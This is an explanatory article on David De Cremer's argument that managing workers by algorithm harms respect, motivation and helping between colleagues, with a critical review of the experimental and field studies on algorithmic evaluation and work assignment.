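# David De Cremer on the ethics of managing employees by algorithm

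## What does De Cremer say about algorithms that manage people?

Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, rating performance, or warning and dismissing workers. David De Cremer, a Belgian social psychologist and management scholar, studies how people react to it. He argues that it can damage respect, trust and motivation at work even when the software's judgements are accurate and unbiased, and that human managers should therefore make the final decisions.

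### What the software does

The ride-hailing company Uber is the usual example of management by algorithm. Around 3.5 million freelance drivers made over 7 billion trips for it in 2019, and most Uber drivers never deal with an Uber manager in person. Benlian, Wiener and Cram, in *Algorithmic Management*, describe how software manages them instead. It assigns work by matching each driver with a customer and adjusting the fare. It also uses customer ratings and sensors to evaluate driving style and quality of service, and gives each driver personalized feedback and recommendations.

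Discipline is the third task. Uber's system can reprimand drivers and in extreme cases fire them. De Cremer's own example is Amazon, where he says algorithms supervise workers and can in certain circumstances fire them without human intervention. He gave this example in *Leadership by Algorithm*, an interview named after his 2020 book (Psychology of Technology Institute, 2020). He said many of these workers leave because they feel like robots.

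People usually still choose the rules and design the software, which then applies the rules day to day and messages workers automatically. Outside the platform companies, managers tend to stay in place and use the software as an aid. Benlian and colleagues mention Deutsche Post, United Parcel Service and Amazon's warehouses, where permanent employees work under such systems. They also mention Humanyze, a spin-off of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which makes an employee badge with sensors that analyse speech in real time to estimate stress. The amount of human involvement therefore varies a good deal between workplaces, and De Cremer's argument is about how much of it should remain.

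Researchers who take the company's point of view tend to report gains in accuracy and efficiency, while those who take the workers' tend to report harm. In a 2019 study by Möhlmann and Henfridsson, Uber drivers complained of constant surveillance, dehumanization and a lack of transparency. De Cremer shares the concern for workers but came to it through the psychology of fairness.

### From fairness to algorithms

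De Cremer began by studying cooperation. His doctoral thesis, completed at the University of Southampton in 1999, dealt with social dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. He then chaired a centre at Erasmus University Rotterdam for behavioural ethics, the study of why people behave well or badly. According to ERIM's *Launch Erasmus Centre of Behavioural Ethics*, its questions included how good people come to behave badly and how to reduce distrust after an ethical failure. His inaugural address, *On Understanding the Human Nature of Good and Bad Behavior in Business*, drew on his own research into sanctions, fair procedures and the repair of trust. After a chair at Cambridge, he spent nearly five years at the National University of Singapore, where he founded the Centre on AI Technology for Humankind and worked on AI in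 organizations. He became dean of Northeastern University's business school in Boston in 2023 but no longer holds the post. AACSB's *People and Places* (2026), a news column from the business-school association, reported in March that he was on leave and would step down on 1 July. Emery Trahan is now interim dean. A Tech Policy Press biography from De Cremer's time as dean also lists him as professor of management and technology at Northeastern.

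Fairness researchers distinguish three kinds of justice. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of an outcome. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone reached a decision. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how they treated the person affected, including whether they showed respect and explained the decision.

In an invented example, Ana packs orders in a warehouse that pays a $1,000 bonus to everyone who reaches 95% of a yearly target. She reaches 93% after spending three weeks training two new colleagues, and her manager refuses the bonus. Her complaint is distributive if she thinks the refusal is unfair because she did as much for the warehouse as people who got the money. It is procedural if she thinks the manager lowered the threshold for a friend or never let her bring up the training. It is interactional if she accepts the rule and the result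 but resents that the manager told her in passing, without giving a reason.

Now suppose that software reads the same 93%, applies the same threshold and sends Ana an automatic message. She loses the same $1,000, so the distributive question has not changed. The procedure might well be better, since the program can't favor friends in the warehouse. It might also be worse, if the program has no field for time spent on training and Ana has no way to object. The interactional question is odd here, because the message can be polite and state a reason even though nobody has thought about Ana. People who defend such systems as accurate and unbiased are talking about outcomes and procedures, and De Cremer can accept much of their defense because much of his own objection is about how employees are treated.

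His earlier work explains why he would expect this to matter to an employer. With Tom Tyler, an American psychologist of procedural justice, he studied why people cooperate with an authority that follows fair procedures. In a scenario experiment and a survey, De Cremer and Tyler found support for a process they called self-other merging, in which fair procedures lead people to see themselves and the authority as partly one, and therefore to cooperate.

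Earlier research had shown that people rely on the fairness of a procedure when they have no information about whether the authority deserves trust. De Cremer and Tyler (2007), in *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation*, studied what happens to cooperation when people do have that information. As they predicted, two experiments and two field studies showed that fair procedures raised cooperation mainly when trust in the authority was high. Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010), in *The Role of Authority Power*, reported from field and laboratory data that procedural fairness has stronger effects when the authority has more power, and that trust explains those effects.

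None of these studies concerned software, so applying them to algorithms is an inference, though a simple one. A system that sets pay and can end a job has a lot of power over a worker, and its main selling point is consistent procedure. But the 2007 result suggests that this consistency will win little cooperation if workers do not trust the system. It is also hard to see what it would mean for a worker to merge with a scoring program. De Cremer does think that trust in AI is lacking. In the Psychology of Technology Institute interview, he called AI a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it reaches its results, and said that "we will definitely not trust AI" with decisions that affect our own interests. He expected much less trouble with routine tasks in which people have little personally at stake.

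### The argument of "Leadership by Algorithm"

De Cremer published *Leadership by Algorithm: Who Leads and Who Follows in the AI Era?* with Harriman House in 2020. He has said he wrote it partly because senior executives in his classes kept asking why they should still learn soft skills such as decision-making if machines were going to take over such tasks. Some thought they should learn to code.

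De Cremer bases his answer on a distinction between management and leadership. Management, as he uses the word, keeps an organization stable through procedures and key performance indicators (KPIs), the numerical targets companies use to measure their staff. Leadership deals with change. A leader says where the organization should go and why, and gets people to want to go there.

De Cremer concedes almost all of management to algorithms. He traces its present form to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer whose 1911 book on scientific management proposed running work by measurement and rules. De Cremer argues that a century of this has turned companies into closed systems, with fixed goals and numbers standing for whatever matters. Software does best in these conditions because it is fast and consistent and needs data. He told the Psychology of Technology Institute that in the short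 term "many or even most managerial jobs will become automated", and he likes to tell his business students that MBA now stands for "management by algorithm". In a 2021 webinar for Thinkers50, an organization that ranks management thinkers, he said managers spend 55% to 60% of their day on data and administration.

He went further in a 2020 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business publication, saying that on a narrow view of management "there are no limits" to management by algorithm. He expected software to start by giving advice and slowly move into doing the manager's job, and he noted that companies already used it to predict whether employees would leave or were still motivated.

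De Cremer thinks leadership is different because it takes place in open systems, where the market shifts and past data stop being a good guide. A leader has to imagine a situation that does not exist yet, judge what people will value in it, and explain the change to the people it affects. The book's publisher lists the relevant human qualities as compassion, empathy, imagination, ethics and strategic awareness. De Cremer told Knowledge at Wharton that software can contribute even to creative work, because it produces new combinations faster than people can, but that a person has to judge whether a combination means anything to anyone. His example was an experiment in which AI invented pizzas, some appealing and others unappealing, along the lines of pineapple with Marmite.

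Some of his reasons for this limit were based on what AI could do at the time and are now dated. In the Thinkers50 talk he described a diner who orders a steak, leaves a big tip and goes. He said people would infer that the diner ate the steak, but AI would not, because nobody had stated it. Current language models routinely draw such inferences. He often hedged these remarks with "at the moment", and he told Wharton's interviewers that AI might in time acquire general intelligence, the ability to do many different tasks and understand the context of each.

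His other reasons do not depend on how capable the software is. One is that it has no stake in people. "If you die today, AI does not worry about that," he said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview. He granted there that machines would learn to recognize emotions and respond in the usual ways. This would be enough for most interactions, he said, because people warm almost automatically to anyone who seems to pay attention to them, but not for friendship or any long-term connection. That is a large concession for someone who thinks workers mind being judged by a machine, since it means a well-made message might satisfy Ana after all. It also makes his objection testable by experiment.

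De Cremer's other reason that algorithms should not lead is that leading means choosing goals on behalf of people, and he thinks only people can do that and answer for it. Data analysts can answer questions, he argues, but somebody has to decide which questions the organization should ask and what the organization is for. When engineers or executives skip that step, they fall into what he calls the "innovation only bias", treating technology as an end in itself, and the company ends up arranged around its technology.

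Rating and dismissing workers are management tasks by De Cremer's own definition, so he seems both to hand them to software without limit and to object when Amazon does so. He most likely means "no limits" as a forecast of what software can do, and what companies will let it do, if they keep defining management as control by numbers. In 2021 he said that the financial industry spent nearly all its AI budget on automating work and almost none on helping employees do it better. But he recommends that companies decide in advance where people must stay in the process, so that nobody comes to feel that a machine is their supervisor. The title of the tenth chapter in Perlego's *Leadership by Algorithm*, "What Will Be and What Should Be", makes the same distinction.

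### Four claims

Taken together, the book, the interviews and the fairness research give De Cremer a position with four parts.

Being judged by an algorithm feels disrespectful. A worker can accept that a score is correct and still feel that nobody has treated them as a person. De Cremer and his colleagues have tested this in experiments. In the Thinkers50 talk, he offered weaker evidence from a poll of senior executives, without saying how many had answered. In the poll, 59% agreed that companies will treat employees more like machines as they automate more jobs, and 77% said they feel less like a human being as more communication at work becomes automatic.

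De Cremer says that managing people by algorithm also harms their motivation. The more KPIs a company uses, the more its employees work for external rewards and the less they think about the long term, and software increases the amount of measuring. He applies the same reasoning to people analytics, the use of employee data to guide decisions about employees. When companies manage data instead of people, he says, some employees push back and others start to work on autopilot, like the machines they are being compared with. He returned to the subject of working with AI in a later book, *The AI-Savvy Leader* (2024).

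People accept algorithms only in a supporting role. De Cremer and McGuire (2022) report in *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead (because it is fair!)* that current and future employees hold an implicit theory, an assumption they may never have put into words, that humans should lead and algorithms should follow. This assumption implies that employees can welcome advice from software but resent being managed by it.

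De Cremer argues that people must remain responsible for what algorithms do. He distinguishes a choice from a decision, which he defines as only the execution of something a person has already chosen. In the Thinkers50 talk, he responded to a United Nations report of a drone that had attacked a human on its own. He said that people had chosen to use the drone and had given it the information it acted on, and that blaming the machine was like pulling a trigger and saying the gun had fired itself. By the same reasoning, a company whose software dismisses a worker has itself dismissed that worker.

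## Why do people feel less respected when an algorithm evaluates them?

De Cremer's claim that being judged by an algorithm feels disrespectful rests mainly on four studies he published with three colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul. In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared how people react to being evaluated by software and by a person. They attribute the difference to individualized consideration, the belief that an evaluator took one's particular characteristics into account.

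### The proposed mechanism

Software scores the work of Ana, the packer who missed her bonus at 93%. She believes that such software finds patterns across thousands of workers and applies them to everyone, and that only a person can properly appraise another person. She concludes that anything particular about her year, such as the three weeks she spent training colleagues, was left out of her evaluation. People at work take attention to their own case as a sign of respect, so she feels that the company has shown her no respect.

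Ana can feel disrespected without thinking that the software is biased. She assumes that everyone in the warehouse went through the same process, so she has no reason to feel singled out. But being treated the same as everyone else also offends her. Chun and colleagues accept that someone who feels disrespected may go on to suspect bias, but they expected people to feel disrespected even when they saw the evaluation as unbiased.

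Strategy professor Derek Harmon described the same two beliefs in *Algorithm & Blues*, a Michigan Ross interview about his earlier research with David Newman and Nathanael Fast. He said people think machines are more consistent than humans but can never really "know" us, and so cannot judge qualities like character or empathy. He expected these beliefs to change if companies could show over time that machines decide more fairly. Whether Ana feels respected depends on what she believes about the software, even if she is wrong. A system that did take her training weeks into account could still offend her if nobody told her that it did.

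### The four studies

All the participants were Americans recruited online. They rated statements such as "The evaluation treats me with respect" and "The evaluation is free of bias" from 1 to 5.

Study 1 covered real job interviews from the previous 12 months. An AI interviewer had evaluated 98 of the participants, and a human interviewer on Zoom had evaluated the other 99. The researchers chose Zoom interviews so that handshakes and other face-to-face contact would not favor the human interviewers. They could not randomly assign participants to interviewers, so they asked about the length of the interview, the salary and whether the person got an offer, and adjusted for the answers.

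For Study 2 they found 195 people whose interview had involved both an AI and a human evaluator. They randomly assigned each person to describe either the AI part or the human part, including the questions, the answers and how it felt, and then rate it.

The other two studies used imagined situations. In Study 3, 403 people read about a quarterly performance report written by either an algorithm or the supervising manager at a large investment bank. Half imagined that they had received the report themselves, and half that an employee named Jason had. In Study 4, 198 people imagined a review at a medium-sized insurance company. This time the human reviewer was a senior vice-president in charge of performance management, because people in Study 3 might have pictured a supportive boss who knew them.

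| Study | Situation | People | Effect on respect (d) | Effect on perceived freedom from bias (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real job interviews, not randomized | 197 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| 2 | Recalled part of a real interview | 195 | −0.61 | −0.32 |
| 3 | Imagined performance report | 403 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| 4 | Imagined review, AI or senior executive | 198 | −0.37 | −0.21 (not significant) |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that the algorithm did worse. In Study 4, for example, people reviewed by the executive rated their treatment at 3.49 on average, and people reviewed by AI at 3.04, a gap of 0.45 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread, was 1.21, and 0.45 divided by 1.21 is 0.37. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

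In Study 3 the gap was about as wide for Jason as for the participants themselves, so hurt pride can't be the whole explanation. Among people who gave the same rating for respect, those with the algorithm saw less bias than those with the manager, a reversal that fits the mechanism well.

Chun and colleagues pooled all four studies and estimated an effect of −0.75 on respect and −0.35 on freedom from bias, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Their pooling method assumes that the true effect is the same in every study. That is doubtful, because the results for respect ranged from −0.37 to −0.85, and the real uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest. But in every study, the effect on respect was larger than the effect on freedom from bias.

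Study 4 was also the only one to measure individualized consideration. People reviewed by AI rated it at 2.74 and people reviewed by the executive at 3.23, a gap of 0.49. Each additional point of consideration went with roughly two-thirds of a point more felt respect. Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of −0.32, which means that consideration statistically accounts for about 70% of the 0.45-point gap in respect. The confidence interval runs from −0.56 to −0.09, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth of the gap to all of it.

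### Weak points in the inference

The main difficulty is that the ratings rise and fall together. In Study 4, respect and freedom from bias correlate at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Individualized consideration correlates at 0.72 with respect and at 0.73 with freedom from bias, so it is no more closely tied to one than to the other. Many participants may have formed a good or bad impression of the evaluation and rated everything to match. The correlation between respect and freedom from bias was lower in Study 2, at 0.57, which suggests that people can tell the two apart when they have a real interview to think about.

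This overlap weakens one of the paper's central arguments. Chun and colleagues found that the effect on respect remained when they adjusted for perceived bias, but the negative effect on perceived freedom from bias disappeared when they adjusted for respect. However, they measured respect more reliably than bias in every study, with the largest gap in Study 3 (0.96 against 0.68, where 1 means no measurement noise). Adjusting for a noisy measure only partly removes the influence of the thing it measures, so the effect on respect was more likely to survive this comparison.

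People in Study 4 may still have seen extra bias in the AI, even though the result was not significant. The estimate was −0.21, close to the −0.29 that was significant in Study 3 with twice as many people.

The researchers measured individualized consideration but didn't manipulate it, so the order of events is also uncertain. Ana might feel disrespected because she concludes that nobody looked at her case. Or she might feel disrespected first, perhaps because her company couldn't spare a manager for ten minutes, and then infer that nobody looked. Either order would produce the same correlations. An experiment could tell them apart by varying how much individual attention the software visibly gives.

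According to the text of Study 1, more people received a job offer after an AI interview than after a human one. But the correlation in its table is −0.29, which means that fewer did, by something like 29 percentage points. The table is probably right. People who got an offer felt more respected, so if the AI group had fewer offers, adjusting for offers should shrink the gap in respect. The gap did shrink, from 0.80 to 0.62 points, after adjusting for offers and the other differences. Some of the raw effect in Study 1 is therefore likely due to disappointment at not getting the job, although most of it remains after the adjustment.

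In Study 4, a remote executive replaced the employee's own manager, and the effect on respect fell by more than half, from −0.82 to −0.37. The company and the recruitment platform also changed, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that people evaluated by an algorithm partly miss having a boss who knows them, which large organizations often don't provide even without algorithms.

### Evidence from other researchers

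Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, had already found that workers rated their treatment by an algorithm as less respectful than treatment by a manager, but only when the decision went their way. They asked 446 North American workers to imagine decisions about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion and dismissal. Each story listed the data behind the decision, which were the same whether a manager or an algorithm had analyzed them. For favorable decisions, respectful treatment averaged 3.88 out of 5 for the manager and 3.29 for the algorithm. For unfavorable ones, the averages were 3.06 and 2.92, which is not a significant difference. Workers also rated a favorable decision by an algorithm as more respectful than an unfavorable one by a manager.

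These figures fit poorly with De Cremer's standard example, Amazon's software firing people, because they suggest that workers who get bad news feel about equally disrespected whether an algorithm or a manager made the decision. But Bankins and colleagues also measured dehumanization, the feeling of being treated as an object. Even a favorable decision by an algorithm felt more dehumanizing (3.42) than an unfavorable one by a manager (3.05). Ratings of respect seem to depend a good deal on whether people got what they wanted, while the feeling of being an object seems to depend more on who decided.

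Bad news narrows the gap, perhaps because criticism from a person also hurts. In a scenario experiment, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, found that negative feedback caused more shame when it came from a leader and more anger when it came from AI.

In *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026) surveyed 223 workers whom software really does score. They were aged 45 or over and worked at 12 Chinese financial firms, where dashboards track sales and transactions and rank customer service. The more strongly employees felt that algorithms were evaluating them, the more dehumanized they felt a month later (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the mechanism but cannot establish it, because there was no comparison group with human evaluators. Dehumanization also averaged only 2.09 out of 5, so most of these employees did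 not feel like objects.

Job seekers' choices support the idea that bias is not their main concern. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Having a human decide raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, while an independent bias audit raised it by only 7. Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% raised it by about as much as having a human decide. Wang and colleagues did not ask why people wanted a human, so respect is only one possible reason.

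### When applicants choose the machine

The result that is hardest to reconcile with De Cremer's view comes from a field experiment in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs. Some applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter and some by an AI voice agent, which told them at the start that it was an AI. Others could choose between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, the researchers randomized 67,056 applications. About 13,000 of these applicants made a choice, and 78% of them chose the AI. The share was 69% among those who applied in person and 82% among those who applied remotely.

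Applicants interviewed by the AI gave it about the same ratings as human recruiters received for fairness and for making applicants feel that their time was valued, which is the closest the survey came to asking about respect. They found the AI less natural to talk to. Fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% for human recruiters), although few people answered that question. Five percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine.

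These figures are weaker evidence about evaluation than they first seem, because human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this. The experiment therefore tested being questioned by software, whereas Chun and colleagues were interested in being judged by it. Convenience probably also explains many of the choices, since applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even straight after the invitation. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian on this constant availability and adds perceived objectivity and a more standardized interview as possible reasons. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

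A second field experiment did vary who would judge the applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and drew 3,296 applicants. They invited most of them to record answers to set questions without an interviewer, and told some that AI would score the recording and others that people would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower among those told that AI would score them, a difference that could easily be chance. The lack of a live interviewer mattered far more. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, while 68% of those invited to a live one on Zoom took part, though that group had just 94 people. In a follow-up scenario, 606 people with similar skills rated the fairness of recorded interviews at 6.6 out of 10 and live ones at 7.8. They also assumed that the company had invited more candidates to recorded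 interviews, so the expectation of worse odds may have put some applicants off.

Together, the two experiments suggest that applicants mind having nobody respond to them more than they mind a machine. The Philippine voice agent asked follow-up questions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe its interviews as more consistent than the human ones but still responsive to individual applicants. Software that reacts to what a person has just said may give some of the individualized consideration that Chun and colleagues found missing. That is a guess, since neither experiment measured such consideration, and applicants for call-center work in the Philippines may not want the same things as American programmers. Employees also live with a performance score for much longer than the minutes an interview takes.

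### Two untested remedies

Chun and colleagues recommend that companies that evaluate people by algorithm let them deal with a human evaluator at the start or the end of the process. They also recommend giving people evidence that the evaluation considered them as individuals, and discussing it with them. They did not test either recommendation.

Their data give a little reason for caution about human contact. Everyone in Study 2 met both a human and an AI evaluator in the same interview, and they still rated the AI part lower than the human part (3.80 against 4.30). The human part may have improved their view of the whole interview, but nobody asked them about that.

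Evidence of individual attention is the more interesting remedy because trying it would also test why people feel disrespected. Suppose the warehouse software sent Ana a message that mentioned her three weeks of training and explained how it had taken them into account. If people feel disrespected because they don't receive individualized consideration, the message should help even though no human wrote it. If she felt just as slighted, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps that no person had taken the trouble to consider her case.

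## What does algorithmic management do to motivation and working relationships?

De Cremer expects algorithmic management to do harm even when nobody gets a bad score. He argues that constant measurement changes how employees see their place in a company, which affects how hard they try and how they treat each other. The evidence for these effects is more divided than the evidence on respect. In one set of studies, workers managed by an algorithm were less willing to help others. But warehouse workers in China worked faster, and felt more fairly treated, when they thought an algorithm was assigning their work.

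### The essay on people analytics

De Cremer and Jakob Stollberger (2022) wrote in their Harvard Business Review essay *Are People Analytics Dehumanizing Your Employees?* that "workers are increasingly being defined in terms of their data". They traced people analytics to companies' growing use of AI for efficiency, and warned that surveillance was spreading through the workday and eroding privacy.

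ATD's *Balancing Data and Dignity* (2024), a blog post from an association for corporate trainers, summarizes the essay's account of how the harm would come about. Human resources departments become more like IT departments, tracking efficiency and having less personal contact with staff. Employees feel watched and stop trusting the company. Morale and ethical behavior can then get worse, the opposite of what the company wanted. Employees who think the company values them only for what it can count also become less engaged.

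Employees may also fear for their jobs. If software records every step of Ana's packing, she may wonder whether the warehouse is preparing to have a machine do it. *Are People Analytics Dehumanizing Your Employees?* (2022), tips2management's repost of a short tip adapted from the essay, advises employers to present analytics as a way to extend people's work, not as a step towards automation. It also recommends using the data to help employees grow and not calling people numbers, assets or investments.

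Most of this advice is about what managers say, so it should help where employees have misunderstood a harmless system. But if the warehouse really is measuring Ana so it can replace her, the advice won't help her, and reassuring her would be dishonest.

Employees' beliefs about a system's purpose seem to affect their motivation. UNSW BusinessThink's *How algorithmic HR systems impact motivation and wellbeing* reports that employees who see such a system as a tool of control work more for external rewards, concentrate on the tasks it measures and are more emotionally exhausted. This is close to De Cremer's complaint about KPIs, but the same research found that these systems can also strengthen motivation when employees see them differently.

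### A reply from the people-analytics business

The Korean job site Wanted carries *4 Things Harvard Business Review Got Wrong About People Analytics*, a sharp reply to the essay. The reply ends with an advertisement and a 20% discount for the Academy to Innovate HR (AIHR), which sells online courses and appears to be the original publisher. AIHR's introductory book, van Vulpen's *The Basic Principles of People Analytics* (2019), lists "Analytics in HR B.V." as the copyright holder. AIHR therefore had a commercial interest in defending the field, though its arguments could still be right.

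The reply first objects that defining people by data is better than managing them by gut feeling. It compares people analytics to evidence-based medicine and says that data can make work more personal, for example by tailoring benefits to each employee. The comparison with medicine concerns the quality of decisions, so it doesn't address the essay's point about how employees feel. The claim about personalization does, since tailored treatment could provide some of the individualized consideration that people missed in the experiments by Chun and colleagues.

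The reply also blames distrustful company cultures for spying, and says the essay confuses people analytics with the monitoring done by cybersecurity teams. The two are hard to separate in practice. Microsoft's "productivity score", which measured how people used its office software, at first reported data on individuals. Its stated purpose was to inform administrators about the use of IT, but *People Analytics: Hype, Fear and Real Opportunities*, from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, lists it among the standard scandals of people analytics.

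The reply is probably right that the essay overstates the connection to AI. The reply argues that AI rarely plays a role in the most valuable analytics, and that automation has many other causes. But employees can also feel watched when a manager tracks them with a spreadsheet, so the main worry remains.

The last objection is that analytics always operates within a company's values and culture. The reply describes two teams with the same high absenteeism. One works well but has one or two terminally ill members, while the other has poor leadership and too much pressure. Somebody has to talk to the people in these teams to learn the difference. De Cremer could use this example himself, since it shows that good practice needs human judgement. It doesn't show that most companies use analytics this way, and the reply offers no evidence on how employees react.

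### Does motivation fall?

De Cremer's own evidence on this is partly anecdotal. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The AI-Savvy Leader*, mentions an unnamed company that used AI to monitor workers' progress on projects. Mistakes and turnover went up, and De Cremer attributes this to employees feeling that the company was treating them like robots. He may be right, but a company that introduces monitoring is often changing other things too, or already has problems it wants to monitor.

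In the book, De Cremer advises managers to augment workers instead of replacing them. He suggests ranking repetitive, manual tasks by effort or cost and looking for AI that could do them, which leaves employees more time for creative work. He also warns that "efficiency isn't everything", since people rarely find inspiration on schedule.

In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) report a field experiment with 504 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers under AI management and those under human management did not differ significantly in performance, intrinsic motivation, perceived fairness or commitment. With that many people, the experiment would very probably have detected effects as large as those Chun and colleagues found for respect.

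Dong and colleagues argue that studies of imagined situations can mislead because people predict their own reactions badly and have absorbed media claims about AI. This is a fair criticism of much of the research De Cremer relies on. But people doing a brief online job for a stranger have little reason to care who manages them, so the result may not carry over to a permanent job.

People may also put in less effort under an automated system without resenting it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) describe an experiment by Strobel in which people made less effort when an automatic system set the threshold for a bonus than when a person set it case by case. The participants apparently expected the automatic threshold to be lower and thought they could earn the bonus with less work.

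### What others think of AI-managed workers

In *When Being Managed by Technology*, Shane Schweitzer and De Cremer report three experiments on how algorithmic management affects what people believe about employees' creative capacities. Gaskell writes in *People View Teams Managed by AI as Less Creative* that volunteers compared a team managed by a human with a team managed by an algorithm, and judged the algorithm's team to be less creative.

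Schweitzer and De Cremer (2024), in *Research: Leaders Undervalue Creative Work from AI-Managed Teams*, reported that AI-managed teams also received less funding for innovation projects. The proposed explanation is that people think of AI as uncreative and assume that the employees it manages are uncreative too.

These experiments measured beliefs about workers, not whether the workers produced fewer or worse ideas. The beliefs could still harm the workers. A team that gets less money for new projects has fewer chances to prove those beliefs wrong, and Gaskell suggests that its members might also miss promotions. Even if software frees up hours for creative work, as De Cremer recommends, senior managers might give the team no credit for it.

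UVA Darden's *Robots at the Helm* mentions a paper with a related conclusion about social standing, "Algorithmic Management Diminishes Status", by Arthur Jago, Roshni Raveendhran and colleagues.

### Helping colleagues

The strongest independent support for De Cremer concerns how workers treat each other. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 3,153 people in total and found that workers have less desire to help others when algorithms do management tasks. They attribute this to objectification, meaning that workers managed by an algorithm start to see other people more as objects. De Cremer's essay is about companies that treat employees as data, and by their account the employees then begin to treat each other in a similar way.

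The most realistic test, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), took place with a German van-rental company. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans and randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker's writing. They then asked the workers to advise others on writing good slogans. Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse.

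Their slogans were about as good as everyone else's, so a company that tracked only slogans would have missed the harm. The larger part of De Cremer's claim about motivation is that people under an algorithm stop trying at their own job, and the experiment doesn't show that. It also involved advice to strangers after a single task. Colleagues who share a warehouse have other reasons to help each other. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, the same researchers found that regular social contact protected against the effect, and they suggest shared break rooms, team rotations and social events.

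### Faster work in an Alibaba warehouse

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report a seemingly opposite result in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. They spent 15 days in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where hourly paid workers collect goods from the shelves using "pick lists" of about 20 items each. Workers care who gets which list because some involve heavier goods or longer walks.

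The researchers randomly divided 50 workers into two groups. Half scanned a bar code to get their lists, which appeared to come from an algorithm. The other half got theirs from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm, so the work was equally hard in both groups and only its apparent source differed.

Workers rated assignment by the algorithm as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a very large effect. They also picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently, with the lower figure adjusted for factors such as worker demographics, time of day and workload. The gains lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

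The explanation is procedural justice, since workers are less likely to suspect a machine of favoritism. Bing Bai says in Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* that workers appreciate algorithms especially in labor-intensive settings, where they care most about equality. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* likewise reports the largest gains among workers most sensitive to fairness.

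Fifty workers is a small sample, even with the 4,486 pick lists that Olin Business School (2021) counts. The fairness result comes from 108 daily questionnaires, about two per worker. UCLA Anderson Review adds that workers in this warehouse had previously taken printed lists from a pile, so having a person hand them out was also new and may have raised new suspicions of favoritism. If so, part of the gap comes from adding a human distributor.

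The experiment also did not test whether algorithms assign work well, since both groups had the same algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, with 95 analysts and 1,405 legal cases. When an algorithm rather than a manager chose an analyst's cases, the chance of finishing a case on time fell by about 5 percentage points, from a base of around 40%. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, using knowledge that the agency's data did not contain.

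In the same experiment, the software showed suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly where managers had assigned the cases. Neither change affected fines or appeals, so the quality of the work probably stayed the same.

### Assigning work and judging people

The German and Chinese results are easier to reconcile if we consider what the algorithm did in each study. In the slogan experiment it evaluated people, while in the warehouse it only handed out routine lists. Ana could welcome software that distributes orders evenly and still object when it scores her at 93%, because only the score is a judgement of her.

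Granulo and colleagues tested this distinction by having participants read about either performance evaluation or scheduling, done by a manager alone or by a manager using an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the desire to help only when the task was evaluation, and it did so even though a human manager was still involved.

Evaluating workers and assigning their work sometimes overlap. On a delivery platform, a worker's score can determine which orders they get, so the assignment becomes a reward or a punishment.

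Teng, Tao and Dong (2026), in *Developmental or evaluative?*, surveyed 435 Chinese food-delivery workers about two ways companies use algorithmic evaluation. Developmental evaluation gives workers feedback that helps them improve, such as progress bars and punctuality figures. Evaluative evaluation influences pay, access to work and dismissal. The outcome they measured was thriving, which means feeling energetic and feeling that one is learning.

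Workers who thought the algorithm was there to help them develop were more likely to take on challenges and look for ways to learn, and they thrived more. Those who thought it was there to evaluate them were more likely to narrow their jobs, such as by canceling orders from difficult customers to protect a rating. Time pressure increased this narrowing, which was associated with less thriving.

The correlations suggest that the benefit is larger than the harm. Developmental evaluation correlates at 0.55 with learning and 0.50 with energy, while evaluative evaluation correlates at only about −0.1 with each. The two uses are uncorrelated, so a worker can see the same platform as both helpful and threatening.

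These figures may understate the harm, because the survey mostly reached people who had stayed. Teng and colleagues cite research showing that 73% of Chinese delivery riders leave within a year, yet 72% of their own respondents had worked for more than a year. Riders who quit over their ratings would mostly be missing. The survey also can't show the direction of causation, since workers who are already doing well may find the feedback more helpful.

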